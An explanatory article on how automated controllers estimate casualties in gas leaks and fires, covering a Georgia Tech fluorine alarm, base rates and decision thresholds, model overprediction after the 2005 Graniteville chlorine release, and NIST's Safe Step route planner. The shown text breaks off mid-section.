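# Overcautious risk estimates by automated controllers in laboratory and industrial emergencies

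## What an automated controller estimates and decides in an emergency

Laboratories and industrial plants rely on automated controllers to detect gas leaks, fires and overheating reactors and to begin the response. A controller is the system that reads the sensors, estimates the danger and orders or recommends an action. It may be a fixed rule, a simulation or a trained model. Its protective actions include alarms, evacuations, shutdowns and releases of extinguishing gas. Each action rests on a casualty estimate, written down or not, of how many deaths or injuries to expect, or the probability of any, if nobody takes protective action. Designers often make controllers err towards caution because a missed leak is usually far worse than a needless evacuation. However, caution also has drawbacks, and not every controller errs in that direction.

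Gas alarms commonly lead to an evacuation and a search that finds no hazard, as one did at the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech) in Atlanta on Friday 29 May 2026. The alarm went off in a research building on Atlantic Drive, and early information pointed to a fluorine leak in a gas cabinet, a ventilated enclosure for gas cylinders. The occupants left the building. Firefighters set up a perimeter, prepared to decontaminate people and tested the air inside, but found no active hazardous condition, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Gas alarm prompts evacuation at Georgia Tech facility, scene cleared*. Nobody was hurt. The all-clear came just after 10 a.m., according to WSB-TV's *Georgia Tech research building evacuated for possible fluorine leak; all-clear issued*. *Gas Cabinet Alarm Triggers Full Hazmat Deployment for Possible Fluorine Leak* (2026), an entry in Campus Alert Archive,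 an online record of university alerts, gives no cause. The alarm may have been false, or a small leak may have cleared through the cabinet's exhaust before anybody measured it.

### From a sensor reading to an order

The university's written rules, Georgia Tech's *Dangerous Gas Monitoring Program* (2022), lay out how such an alarm works. The controller is a fixed rule. Sensors for toxic gases sit in the gas cabinet, in the exhaust duct, at the equipment that uses the gas and in the air where people work. Each one reports a concentration, and the system compares it with two set points, a lower one for a warning and a higher one for an alarm. Both are fractions of the threshold limit value, an exposure limit that usually applies to the average over an eight-hour working day. (The programme gives the fractions for toxic gases twice, and the passages disagree: a half and the full limit in one,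 a quarter and a half in the other.)

At the higher set point, a horn or strobe goes off in the laboratory, and messages go to the laboratory's contact person, the safety office and the campus police. The occupants must leave, "no exceptions", and close the door. Safety staff, not the controller, then log in remotely, look for the cause, and decide whether to evacuate the laboratory, the wing, the building or every building within 330 feet.

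For fluorine the limit is 0.1 parts per million (ppm). OSHA's *Fluorine*, a data sheet from the American workplace-safety regulator, lists 25 ppm as the concentration immediately dangerous to life or health. An alarm set at the limit therefore sounds at 1/250 of the immediately dangerous concentration, and an alarm set at half the limit sounds at 1/500. This leaves time to respond, because a growing leak trips the alarm long before the air can injure anyone badly. But for the same reason, the alarm alone is weak evidence that anyone is about to be injured.

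No step in this chain estimates how many people the gas could hurt. Whoever chose the set points made that judgment in advance for all leaks. A more sophisticated controller would use the readings to estimate how much gas is escaping and where it will travel. It would then estimate who will be exposed and for how long, and apply a dose-response function, a formula that converts exposure to a toxic substance into the share of people harmed. It would compare the resulting casualty estimate for that leak and building with a threshold, the estimated probability (or, in a simpler system, the sensor reading) at which it acts.

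The long version can distinguish situations that the short one cannot. Fluorine at 0.2 ppm trips the same alarm inside a ventilated cabinet as it does at head height in a crowded room, but the expected casualties differ enormously. Georgia Tech handles this by having staff locate the gas before they widen the evacuation. An alarm can also correctly indicate gas but wrongly indicate danger to people, so it matters which one someone means when they call an alarm false.

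### Misses, false alarms and the base rate

A miss occurs when the controller does not act on a real danger. A false alarm is an alarm or other protective action that occurs when the danger it signals is absent. The number of each depends on the system's quality, its threshold, and the base rate, which is the proportion of the controller's judgements made when the danger is present.

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. A leak is present on 1 check in 10,000. The detector catches 99 per cent of leaks and wrongly alarms on 1 per cent of safe checks. A million checks then come out like this:

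| | Leak | No leak | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 99 | 9,999 | 10,098 |
| No alarm | 1 | 989,901 | 989,902 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,098 alarms, only 99 are real, or about 1 in 100. The detector is very good, but nearly everyone who hears it will hear a false alarm. Safe checks outnumber leaks by almost ten thousand to one, so even a small error rate on safe checks produces far more false alarms than real ones.

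The phrase "false alarm rate" often causes confusion because it has two meanings. Psychologists who study detection usually mean the share of safe occasions that produce an alarm, which is 1 per cent in the table. Weather forecasters often mean the share of alarms that turn out false, which is 99 per cent in the same table.

An experiment by Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, illustrates how much the base rate matters. Volunteers sorted pictures of products into intact and faulty with the help of an automated cue. Half of the products were faulty, and the better of the two systems was right in 90 per cent of its warnings. If that system discriminated equally well in a setting where 1 check in 10,000 involved a real danger, fewer than 1 in 1,000 of its warnings would be right.

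Wiczorek and Meyer built their systems on signal detection theory, which separates an alarm's sensitivity (how well it distinguishes danger from safety) from its criterion (how readily it sounds). Moving the criterion reduces either misses or false alarms but increases the other. Reducing both requires improving the sensitivity, with better sensors or a better model for interpreting their readings.

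A controller's stated probabilities are well calibrated if they match how often the events happen, so about one in ten of the events it gives 10 per cent should happen. Suppose that the detector in the table printed a probability with each alarm. Since 99 in 100 of its alarms are false, it would be well calibrated if it printed "1 per cent" and badly overcautious if it printed "50 per cent", even though it would sound on the same occasions. The Georgia Tech alarm, on its own, is no evidence of an overcautious system, because one uneventful morning fits an estimate of 1 per cent very well and an estimate of 50 per cent tolerably. Only a long record can distinguish between the two estimates. Such records exist for earthquake warnings, and the scores that researchers use to make this distinction are discussed there.

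### When acting is right

It can be sensible to empty a building for an alarm that is false 99 times in 100.

The decision to evacuate depends on three quantities: p, the probability of a leak given all the sensor data; L, the harm a leak does if everyone stays; and C, the cost and harm of an evacuation. The average loss from staying is p × L. The loss from leaving is C whether or not there is a leak, provided that evacuation avoids all of the harm from the leak. Leaving is therefore better when p × L is greater than C, or equivalently when p is greater than the threshold C/L.

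The rule comes from weather forecasting, where ice on the road is a typical case. *Predictability and economic value* traces the rule to work by Ångström in 1922. Roulston and Smith, in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, applied it to Aesop's shepherd boy. Answering a cry takes an hour from each of six villagers, which costs the village $60 at $10 an hour. The three sheep at risk are worth $200 each, or $600 in total. The ratio of the cost to the possible loss is 0.1, so the boy should cry wolf whenever he thinks a wolf is more than 10 per cent likely. Up to 90 per cent of his cries could then be false even though he was right to raise them.

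Now suppose that a missed gas leak costs 500 times as much as an evacuation. The threshold for evacuating is then 1/500, or 0.2 per cent. After an alarm from the detector in the table, the probability of a leak is 0.98 per cent, nearly five times the threshold, so evacuating is right. Obeying every alarm also costs less over a million checks. If an evacuation costs one unit, obeying every alarm costs 10,598 units, of which 10,098 are for evacuations and 500 are for the single missed leak. Ignoring every alarm costs 50,000 units.

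The result depends on two inputs that are easy to get wrong. The first is the figure of 500, a judgement about how bad injuries are that no sensor can supply. If the figure were 50, the threshold would be 2 per cent, and the same alarm would no longer justify emptying the building. The second is the assumption that evacuation avoids all the harm. If it avoids only a fraction e, the threshold rises to C/(e × L). When e is a half, the threshold is 0.4 per cent and people should still leave. When e is a tenth, it is 2 per cent and they should stay where they are. The decision changes when evacuation avoids about a fifth of the harm. A controller that estimates the danger perfectly can therefore still give the wrong order if the way out leads through the gas.

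Protective actions differ in how much harm and disruption they cause, so each should have its own threshold. The alarms in Stanford University's *Toxic Gas Alarm Systems* roughly follow this principle, in that a local alarm empties one laboratory without calling the fire department, while a building alarm calls the department automatically. A controller can also gather more information before acting. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived two thresholds for doctors, who should withhold treatment below the lower one, treat above the upper one, and run a test first in between. In a laboratory, the test could be a second sensor or a look at the trend. But testing takes time, and people may be breathing leaked gas while they wait for the result.

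Everything so far assumes that people obey the alarm. Roulston and Smith also modelled the cry-wolf effect, in which people respond less or more slowly to an alarm because earlier alarms were false. They represented it by letting compliance fall as the warning threshold falls. In their simplest version, compliance equals the threshold and the forecast probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best threshold for a very cheap action then rises from almost zero to about 58 per cent.

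That number shouldn't be applied to gas alarms, because it depends heavily on the even spread of probabilities. When Roulston and Smith modelled rare high probabilities and users intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold reduced the average cost by less than 5 per cent. They also say the real relationship between threshold and compliance is poorly understood. Gas leaks are probably even rarer than the events they modelled. Where the controller closes a valve itself, compliance is irrelevant and the threshold remains C/L.

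### Counting caution twice

An estimate is overcautious if it is higher than the frequency or severity of harm later found. A low threshold is a decision to act on small probabilities, which may be fully justified if a missed leak would do much more harm than an unnecessary evacuation. Problems start when a system has both. The two look alike from outside because each leads to many evacuations in which few leaks are found.

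With the same costs as before, the threshold for evacuating is 0.2 per cent. If a faint sensor signal means a 0.1 per cent chance of a leak, the right course is to stay. But if an engineer multiplies that probability by ten "to be safe", the estimate becomes 1 per cent and the building is evacuated. A thousand such evacuations cost 1,000 units and avoid, on average, the harm from one leak, which is 500 units. The threshold already includes caution, because it is based on the judgement that a leak is as bad as 500 evacuations. Multiplying the probability by ten has the same effect as raising that figure to 5,000, though nobody has judged a leak to be that bad. Anyone who does believe the figure should be 5,000 can put it in the ratio, where other people can see it and dispute it.

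Because models are unreliable and might be missing something, it is reasonable to change their estimates by as much as the evidence of error supports. If leaks have turned out to be twice as common as the model predicted, the controller should double the probability. No such evidence supports the factor of ten, which is a round number chosen for comfort.

A better defence is that consistent exaggeration does no harm if the threshold allows for it. If a controller multiplies every probability by ten and acts above 2 per cent instead of 0.2 per cent, its decisions stay the same. Forecasters use a similar approach. *Decision-Making from Probability Forecasts using Calculations of Forecast Value* presents a method that finds the best threshold for any forecasting system, whatever its quality, so the system doesn't need to be calibrated. The Australian weather-research centre CAWCR describes the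 calculation, which counts the hits, false alarms and misses in the past record, prices them, and selects the threshold with the lowest average expense.

This works for rain because every day adds an observation. A laboratory with a leak on 1 check in 10,000 may have no leaks on record, so there is nothing to tune against. The estimate also has uses beyond comparison with the threshold. A fire service that hears "forty casualties expected" will send ambulances for forty, with no way of knowing that the figure was inflated tenfold.

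### Where caution enters

A controller's sensor settings, inputs, threshold, hardware and model can each introduce caution. Modest margins quickly become large when they multiply, so a factor of three at each of four stages gives a combined factor of 81.

The fluorine alarm is set cautiously, at one 250th or one 500th of the immediately dangerous concentration. The number of sensors also affects how often a system raises false alarms. *Toxic Gas Monitoring System Requirements and Configuration* (2025), NY Creates' procedure for the Albany NanoTech Complex, a research site in New York State, requires at least three detection points for hazardous materials in a piece of equipment. If each point wrongly alarmed on 1 per cent of safe checks, independently of the others, at least one would do so on nearly 3 per cent.

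Overcautious inputs are harder to spot, because a protective limit looks just like a measurement. CDC's *Fluorine* (1994) records the evidence behind the 25 ppm limit. Two men who breathed that concentration very briefly had sore throats and chest pains for six hours, while other observations found no ill effects at up to 30 ppm for 5 to 30 minutes. The concentrations that killed half the animals tested, adjusted to a half-hour exposure, ranged from 188 to 270 ppm, and the table also lists a tenth of each, 19 to 27 ppm. Dividing by ten makes sense if the aim is to get workers out in time. But a controller that treated 25 ppm as the concentration at which many people start to die would predict a disaster from an exposure that some workers have survived. Worst-case assumptions, such as a full building or a cylinder that empties all at once, have the same effect.

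Low thresholds are standard practice. Wiczorek and Meyer attribute the large number of false alarms in safety-related work to the fail-safe approach, in which designers try above all to avoid misses and so have the system sound at the slightest deviation. This approach may be right, given how much worse a miss can be than a false alarm. But the base-rate table suggests that their explanation is incomplete, because real emergencies are so rare that even a higher threshold would produce many false alarms.

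Fail-safe hardware acts without any estimate. At the Albany complex, if a gas sensor reports a fault or its wire is broken for more than five minutes, the controller notifies staff. If nobody fixes the problem within another 55 minutes, it shuts off every gas supply that the sensor monitors. The sensors' alarm signals run directly to the equipment, so a sensor in alarm can stop a machine even after it has lost contact with the controller. In each case, the design treats missing information as a sign of danger. This occasionally causes a spurious trip, an automatic shutdown when there is no dangerous condition.

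The trained model is the part whose bias is least certain. A simulation includes any margins its developers put into the inputs and the dose-response function, and someone can in principle find and remove them. A trained model has no such list of margins, and its errors come from training and can run in either direction. Researchers dispute which direction they run in practice, and several recent tests found that language models underestimated severe hazards, whereas a safety engineer would expect them to overestimate.

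## Graniteville, 2005: predicted and actual casualties from a chlorine release

At about 2:40 a.m. on 6 January 2005, a freight train travelling at 47 mph reached a wrongly set switch in Graniteville, a mill town of 7,000 people in South Carolina. The switch sent it off the main line and into a parked train. Sixteen of its 42 freight cars derailed, including three tank cars of chlorine, one of which broke open, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision of Norfolk Southern Freight Train 192* (2005).

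The chlorine formed a low, heavy cloud that spread over the grounds of a textile mill, where about 180 people were on the night shift. Nine people died. ASPR TRACIE's *The Effect of Chemical Incidents on Hospitals* reports that 554 people were treated at hospitals and 75 were admitted, while *Acute health effects after exposure to chlorine gas*, by Van Sickle, Wenck and colleagues, counts 71 admissions within five days and 597 people who sought care at emergency departments or private clinics. About 5,400 people within a mile of the crash had to evacuate, according to FEMA, the federal emergency agency.

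Several widely used computer models, run afterwards on the release, predicted far more deaths than actually occurred. The gap is one of the best-studied cases of an overcautious casualty estimate, and researchers still disagree about what caused it.

### From a hole in a tank to a number of deaths

A casualty estimate for a toxic gas release starts with a scenario that specifies what leaked, from where and in what weather. Each later step uses the previous step's result, so an early error affects the final estimate.

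For a liquid escaping through a hole, the textbook release rate in kilograms per second is

Q = 0.6 × A × √(2 × ρ × Δp)

where A is the area of the hole, ρ is the density of the liquid and Δp is the pressure difference between inside and outside. *Accidental Release of Chlorine from a Storage Facility* describes a planning drill in which a 16 mm pipe breaks at the base of a 45-tonne tank. With the pressure given there, the formula yields between 3 and 4 kg a second. A hole twice as wide would release four times as much. The hole at Graniteville was about 30 inches long and 3 inches wide, and Buckley, Hunter and colleagues (2011), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Chlorine Transport and Fate*, estimated that 59,000 kg escaped within five minutes, most of it in the first minute. The simple formula does badly here, because liquid chlorine under pressure partly boils on its way out and emerges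 as a jet of gas and droplets.

Next comes dispersion. Chlorine is more than twice as heavy as air, so a large cloud slumps in all directions, including upwind, and runs down slopes and ditches. It becomes less concentrated as air mixes in through the top. Hanna and Chang, in *Gaps in Toxic Industrial Chemical (TIC) Model Systems*, give the general form of the mixing speed:

w = A × u / (1 + B × Ri)

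Here A and B are constants fitted to experiments (A is no longer the area of a hole), and u is the friction velocity, about a tenth of the wind speed. Ri, the Richardson number, increases with the size and excess density of the cloud and decreases with wind speed. A big, dense cloud therefore hardly mixes on a still night, and the formula becomes unreliable in those conditions. A government panel suspected that the gas then leaves the dense pool around the tank slowly, which would expose people downwind to lower concentrations for longer.

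The dispersion model gives a concentration C over time t at each place. The simplest measure of exposure, known as Haber's law, is C × t, which treats ten minutes at 100 ppm as equal to one minute at 1,000 ppm. Fire models often add up a dose of smoke in a similar way. For chlorine, though, the short, strong exposure is much worse, so toxicologists use the toxic load:

toxic load = Cⁿ × t

If the concentration varies, the model calculates the toxic load by adding up Cⁿ over time, where C is the concentration and n is about 2.75 for chlorine. Halving the concentration therefore divides the toxic load by about 6.7, while halving the exposure time only halves it.

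The usual dose-response function is the probit, which assumes that people's tolerances follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale:

share killed = Φ(b × log₁₀(C / C₅₀)), with C₅₀ = (k / t)^(1/n)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, C₅₀ is the concentration that kills half the people exposed for time t, k is the toxic load that kills half, and b measures how similar people's tolerances are. The last step is to multiply the share killed at each place by the number of people there and add up the results. This requires knowing who was at home, who was outdoors and who had already left.

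### Halving the concentration

*Review and Assessment of Chlorine Mammalian Lethality Data* provides constants for chlorine, extrapolated to humans from experiments on eight species of animal. For the general population, k is 2.58 × 10¹⁰ (with C in milligrams per cubic metre and t in minutes), n is 2.75 and b is 6.0. For a ten-minute exposure, C₅₀ then works out at 2,645 mg/m³, or about 910 ppm. The other predictions follow from it:

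| Concentration for ten minutes | Predicted share killed |
|---|---|
| 1,820 ppm | 96% |
| 910 ppm | 50% |
| 455 ppm | 3.5% |
| 228 ppm | 0.015% |

Halving the concentration from 910 ppm cuts predicted deaths by a factor of 14, and halving it again cuts them by a further factor of more than 200. Halving the exposure time at 910 ppm only reduces the predicted share of exposed people who die from 50 to 26 per cent.

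This steepness makes small disagreements about dispersion very important. In *Source Emissions and Transport and Dispersion Models for Toxic Industrial Chemicals*, Hanna, Britter and colleagues ran six models on an imaginary railcar release in Chicago. The predicted concentrations stayed within a factor of ten at every distance, which is rough agreement for dispersion modelling. But if two models were at opposite ends of a tenfold range centred on 910 ppm, one would predict that 99.9 per cent of people die and the other 0.1 per cent.

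The predicted death rate also depends on the population assumed. The same review gives separate constants for healthy military personnel, and with those, the predicted death rate from ten minutes at 910 ppm is 11 per cent instead of 50.

The method works for a laboratory too. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a cylinder containing 500 g of chlorine leaks in a closed room of 200 cubic metres where ten people are working. If all the gas escapes at once and mixes evenly, the concentration is 2,500 mg/m³, or about 860 ppm. Staying for ten minutes would kill 44 per cent of the people exposed, so the estimate is between four and five deaths. If only half the gas escapes, the share killed falls to 2.5 per cent and the estimate to 0.25 deaths. The controller can't distinguish between these leaks using a gas sensor's readings from the first few seconds.

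### What the models predicted for Graniteville

Hanna and Chang report that six widely used models all predicted ten-minute average concentrations at Graniteville above 2,000 ppm at 1 km from the tank car and above 20 ppm at 10 km. If these figures were right, everybody within 1 km would have died and people would have had symptoms out to 10 km, but the only deaths were within about 100 metres.

The constants above give a similar estimate, with ten minutes at 2,000 ppm killing 98 per cent of people, or about 176 of the 180 mill workers. Van Sickle and colleagues list six mill workers among the eight people who died at the scene.

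The modellers based the release rate on what investigators found at the site, without adding a safety margin, and used ordinary dispersion models. But those models assumed flat ground and ignored the chlorine that soil, plants and buildings absorb. The modellers then calculated deaths from the concentrations as if everyone had been outdoors.

Buckley and colleagues at the Savannah River National Laboratory reconstructed the release in more detail. They simulated the local wind on a grid as fine as 80 metres, including the valley's terrain, and tracked the cloud for three hours. They ran the dispersion model with deposition velocities (how fast surfaces take up the gas) of 0, 1 and 3 cm per second. They compared the resulting maps with the locations of dead animals, bleached vegetation and people in five exposure categories, and 1 cm per second fitted best. All nine deaths fell inside the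 500 ppm contour, where people could briefly have breathed nearly 1,000 ppm.

This is a much better match, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers chose the deposition velocity after seeing the casualties, so the match is partly a result of fitting. Finding every death inside a contour also can't rule out overprediction, because a contour twice as large would have contained them too. Testing for overprediction would require counting the people inside the contour who survived. In the nearby creek, the model probably underestimated the chlorine. It put the peak concentration at 0.85 grams per cubic metre, but the fish that died there included species whose half-lethal concentration is well over 1 gram per cubic metre.

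In *Assessment of an Irritant Gas Plume Model for Epidemiologic Study*, Jani, Wilson and colleagues compared a model of the Graniteville release, built with the American military's hazard-prediction software HPAC, with the damage observed. The predicted plume matched the bleached plants and corroded metal within 2 km of the crash, and matched the locations of dead and injured animals fairly well. It didn't match the human casualties, and Jani and colleagues attributed the mismatch primarily to buildings shielding people from the gas.

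The study's best evidence comes from dogs. The exposure inferred from each dog's health agreed fairly well with the model's prediction, and agreed better when dogs that had been indoors were excluded. If the model had overestimated the chlorine concentration everywhere, the outdoor dogs should also have been healthier than predicted. Buildings didn't shield plants and outdoor dogs, so they are a fairer test of the predicted outdoor concentration than people asleep in their houses.

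### Why a house protects so well

Gas from a passing cloud gets into a building only as fast as outdoor air does. If the building replaces its air a times per hour, and the outdoor concentration stays constant while the cloud passes, the indoor concentration after t hours is

C indoors = C outdoors × (1 − e^(−a × t))

If a chlorine cloud of 2,000 ppm surrounds a closed house for ten minutes, and the house replaces half its air volume each hour, the indoor concentration peaks at 160 ppm, or 8 per cent of the outdoor concentration, and then declines over several hours. The toxic load over that period implies a 0.1 per cent chance of death, compared with 98 per cent for someone who stood outside for the ten minutes.

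Most of this effect comes from the exponent n. Under Haber's law, where n is 1, an occupant who stayed inside and never aired the house would eventually inhale as much as a person outdoors, because gas that seeps in slowly also seeps out slowly. With n at 2.75, the same dose does far less harm at a lower concentration. Dillon, Mastrangelo and colleagues (2019), from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and other institutions, say more generally that shelter works particularly well against gases whose harm depends on peak concentration, and that leaving promptly once the cloud has gone matters less for these gases.

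So shelter could easily explain why the town's residents did better than the models predicted, but it explains the mill less well. Van Sickle and colleagues report that chlorine got into the mill buildings within minutes, that some workers ran outdoors into more of it, and that others tried and failed to shelter in place. Mill workers made up 44 of the 71 people admitted to hospital. A building that replaced its air ten times an hour would reach 81 per cent of the outdoor concentration in ten minutes, so it would give little protection. If the mill was that leaky, something else must have saved most of the people in it. They may have escaped quickly, the cloud may have been patchy, or the toxicity constants may overstate how lethal chlorine is. No one measured the concentration inside, so the reason is unknown.

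### Chlorine that never arrives

Surfaces remove chlorine from the air by absorbing it or reacting with it. Hanna and Chang estimate that in stable night air with a wind of 1 metre per second, a plume at ground level loses half its mass within 100 to 150 metres if the deposition velocity is 1 cm per second. At the 2.5 to 5 cm per second they expect for chlorine, most of the gas is gone within 1 km even in a stronger wind. Models that omit deposition could overstate the concentration beyond a few hundred metres by several orders of magnitude. However, the ground and plants close to a very large release become saturated and stop absorbing much chlorine, which makes the correction least reliable in the area where deaths are most likely.

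The Jack Rabbit II field trials, held at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah in 2015 and 2016, have since tested parts of this chain. Researchers released several tonnes of pressurised chlorine at a time and measured the gas downwind. Hanna, Mazzola and colleagues (2021), in *Gaps in Toxic Industrial Chemical Model Systems*, a follow-up to the earlier review, conclude that the linked release and dispersion models had no large average bias when compared with these measurements. They therefore consider dispersion a less likely cause of the overpredicted casualties at Graniteville and elsewhere, and suggest that the deposition models, the health-effects models or both may need improvement.

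Platt, Luong and Urban (2018), in *Downwind chlorine hazard estimates for the 2015-2016 Jack Rabbit II campaign*, used the trial data to estimate harm to people downwind. For releases of 7 to 9 tonnes, they predicted deaths up to 1 km away and severe effects out to between 2 and 5 km. The Graniteville accident released around seven times as much chlorine but killed people only within about 100 metres. The estimates use measurements from the desert trials, but the deaths are calculated and apply to people in the open. Protection from the town's houses, trees and soil could explain the difference, but a dose-response function that overestimates harm could explain it equally well.

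In the same trials, Sohn, Delp and colleagues (2019) also measured chlorine inside three test structures. In a mobile office with about three air changes an hour, reactions and absorption removed the gas at about 2.5 per hour, nearly as fast as ventilation did. This reduced the toxic load on occupants by only about 20 per cent, which in the probit above lowers a 50 per cent chance of death to about 42 per cent. The slow entry of gas probably protects occupants much more than indoor surfaces do.

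### Does the overprediction generalise?

Graniteville is one accident, at night, in winter, when most people in town were presumably asleep indoors. A model that ignored buildings was bound to do badly there. On a warm afternoon with the windows open and people in the streets, the same model might have been much closer. (Sunlight would have helped in another way, since it can destroy half of the chlorine gas within minutes.)

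Hanna and Chang also discuss two other chlorine railcar accidents, at Festus in Missouri and Macdona in Texas, where the models likewise predicted deaths much farther out than any occurred. But all three accidents happened in rural areas and involved the same gas, and nobody measured the concentrations on site at any of them. They are weak evidence about ammonia in a city or fluorine in a laboratory, and too few to establish how well calibrated the models are.

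Some modelling errors make estimates too low. Most dispersion models predict the average of many possible clouds, while a real cloud has dense patches and gaps. Suppose the concentration at some spot is zero half the time and 2C the other half. The average is C, but because of the exponent, the true toxic load is 3.4 times what the average implies. Platt, Czech and colleagues (2011), in *Use of the Ensemble-Mean Plume Versus Individual Plume Realizations*, compared 20 simulated plumes with their average. At the highest toxic loads, where deaths occur, the average plume understated the hazardous area by up to a factor of six under two of the four formulas they tried for calculating toxic load from a varying concentration. They simulated a neutrally buoyant gas over flat ground, so the number doesn't transfer directly to chlorine, but correcting only the cautious errors could still leave a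 model that predicts too few deaths.

### Caution while the gas is still escaping

All of these reconstructions drew on months or years of investigation. At Macdona, the first responders didn't know there was a chlorine release until they arrived, and then couldn't get close enough to see the hole's location or size. At Graniteville, the county official who decided that residents should shelter in place was at first unsure which gas had been released, according to FHWA, the federal highway agency. The nearest weather station may be 50 or 100 km away. Utah Valley University's report on the Jack Rabbit trials (2017) concludes that plume models are better for planning than for live response, because responders don't have reliable data about the source.

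Cautious inputs are sensible in that position, because a controller that wrongly assumes a small hole may leave people in the cloud, while one that assumes a large hole can shrink the danger zone when measurements arrive. Officials at Graniteville instead widened their zone after responders in protective suits had measured the chlorine. According to FEMA, the condition of the other two tank cars was still unknown when officials extended the evacuation to a radius of one mile and set a two-mile zone for sheltering.

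Errors arise when people read a map of where harm is possible as a forecast of how many people will be harmed. Dillon and colleagues distinguish people "at risk" from those "affected", and say that early modelling generally errs on the side of caution by showing those at risk. The limits that define these zones are also cautious. For chlorine, EPA (2026) gives 50 ppm over ten minutes as the guideline level above which exposure could threaten life, including the lives of unusually susceptible people. That is about an eighteenth of the concentration that kills half the general population in the same time.

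Overestimating casualties can lead planners to seek more ventilators than hospitals need. Van Sickle and colleagues mention a federal planning scenario in which an attack on a chlorine tank in a city leads to 100,000 hospitalisations. About 10 per cent of the Graniteville inpatients needed a ventilator, so a planner applying that rate might look for 10,000 ventilators. If the hospitalisation estimate were ten times too high, 9,000 of those would be unnecessary.

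An overcautious estimate could also lead a controller to order the public to take the more dangerous action, unless it calculates the casualties for both evacuating and staying indoors. Ignoring shelter overstates the danger of staying indoors, which makes evacuation look safer by comparison. In the example of the closed house, staying inside carried a 0.1 per cent chance of death, compared with about 70 per cent for running through the same 2,000 ppm cloud for two minutes.

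A light wind and stable air, which modellers usually treat as the most dangerous weather, don't always produce the worst case. For the Chicago scenario, Hanna and Chang found that wind speed made little difference to the maximum concentration at a given distance, because in a very light wind the heavy cloud spreads out like a pancake instead of travelling.

When several inputs are cautious at once, the probit makes their combined effect much larger than the product of the margins. The leaking laboratory cylinder illustrates this. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it:

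| Assumption | Share killed | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| All the gas escapes and ten people stay for ten minutes | 44% | 4.4 |
| Only half the gas escapes | 2.5% | 0.25 |
| Everyone leaves after two minutes | 0.025% | 0.0025 |
| Five people are in the room | 0.025% | 0.0013 |

The cautious version doubles the amount of gas, multiplies the time by five and doubles the number of people. An engineer might defend each change separately. The three changes multiply to a factor of 20, but they raise the casualty estimate by a factor of about 3,500.

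The low estimate isn't safe to rely on. It extrapolates the probit far beyond what can be tested in animals, and it assumes that the gas mixes evenly through the room. Someone standing beside the cylinder might breathe three times the average concentration, and would then have a 27 per cent chance of dying after only two minutes of exposure.

Hanna and Chang recommend modelling a range of scenarios instead of a single one. A controller could do this by giving each scenario a probability. If the top row had a 5 per cent chance and the bottom row 95 per cent, the expected number of deaths would be 0.22, a twentieth of the worst case and about 175 times the best. Nearly all of that figure comes from the unlikely large leak. The controller would still base the decision to evacuate on the worst case, but it wouldn't tell the fire service to expect four deaths.

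## NIST's Safe Step: choosing evacuation routes by predicted smoke dose

Safe Step, a route-planning model for building fires, estimates how much toxic gas a person would inhale on each route out. Electronic exit signs could then point people along the route with the lowest dose. The American standards institute NIST and its collaborators announced the model in June 2026, and *Development of a Tenability-based Path Planning Model for Building Fire Evacuations* (Fang, Tam and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Safe Step only has to rank the routes correctly, so it can work with less accurate estimates than a controller that decides whether to empty a building, which needs a casualty estimate of roughly the right size.

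NIST's *New AI Model Shows How to Evacuate for Fires One Safe Step* gives the example of a fire that starts in a room across the hallway and lets out a little smoke. The nearest exit is on the far side of the hallway, so a shortest-path program sends people across. If the fire grows quickly, that exit may be deadly by the time they reach it, and walking to the opposite end of the building would have been safer.

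### What the dose adds up

Safe Step measures danger by the fractional effective dose (FED), which is the fraction of a harmful dose that a person has inhaled so far. NIPV's *Appendix 1 comparison between the ISO standard SFPE Handbook and AEGL*, from the Dutch public-safety institute, gives the international standard's general formula. It amounts to this:

FED = Σ (C / D) × Δt

C is the average concentration of a gas during a short time step, Δt is the length of the step in minutes, and D is the concentration multiplied by time that produces the harm. The sum runs over all the time steps and all the asphyxiant gases. For carbon monoxide, fire engineers usually set D at 35,000 ppm-minutes, so

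FED from carbon monoxide = Σ C × Δt / 35,000

Five minutes at 7,000 ppm therefore gives a value of 1, as does ten minutes at 3,500 ppm. That constant is consistent with NIPV's figures for short exposures. NIPV lists 6,000 to 8,000 ppm as life-threatening over five minutes, which is 30,000 to 40,000 ppm-minutes. Its range for half an hour is 1,400 to 1,700 ppm, or 42,000 to 51,000 ppm-minutes, so the constant is somewhat cautious for long exposures.

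This is Haber's law again. It worked badly for chlorine but works better for carbon monoxide, which harms people by building up in the blood and displacing oxygen. The law fits hydrogen cyanide, another common gas in smoke, less well. By NIPV's figures, the life-threatening dose is about 3.6 times as large when inhaled over half an hour as over five minutes. For this reason, fire engineers usually use a formula for cyanide that rises more steeply with concentration.

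At a fractional effective dose of 1, a typical person can no longer escape without help, and about half of people would have collapsed at a lower dose. Death requires a higher dose, and NIPV's fatal concentrations of carbon monoxide over five minutes are twice its life-threatening ones. A survival model for aircraft cabin fires from the FAA, the American aviation regulator, keeps separate totals for incapacitation and death. It also accounts for carbon dioxide, which makes people take up the other gases faster. Readers need to know which harm a fractional effective dose refers to, because treating incapacitation as death overstates the deaths whenever rescuers arrive in time.

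Children, older people and people with heart disease tend to collapse earlier than the typical person, so designers often plan for a dose limit of 0.3 instead of 1. With the usual probit curve for smoke, a dose of 0.3 incapacitates about 11 per cent of people. A controller that counted everyone who reached 0.3 as a casualty would therefore overstate the number of casualties about ninefold.

### Two routes through a growing fire

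This example uses invented numbers for NIST's hallway. When the alarm sounds, the carbon monoxide concentration is 500 ppm everywhere. The near exit is two minutes away and the far exit is four. As the fire grows, a person heading for the near exit breathes 2,000 ppm in the first minute and 12,000 ppm in the second, while a person heading for the far exit breathes 1,750 ppm throughout.

| | Walking time | FED if the smoke stays as it is | FED as the fire grows |
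|---|---|---|---|
| Near exit | 2 minutes | 0.03 | 0.40 |
| Far exit | 4 minutes | 0.06 | 0.20 |

The near exit is better by a factor of two when the routes are compared by the smoke at the time of the alarm, but people who take it will actually breathe twice as much smoke as those who take the far one. On the same probit curve, the near route would incapacitate about 18 per cent of those who took it, compared with 5 per cent for the far route.

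A more detailed formula estimates the percentage of haemoglobin in the blood that carbon monoxide has occupied:

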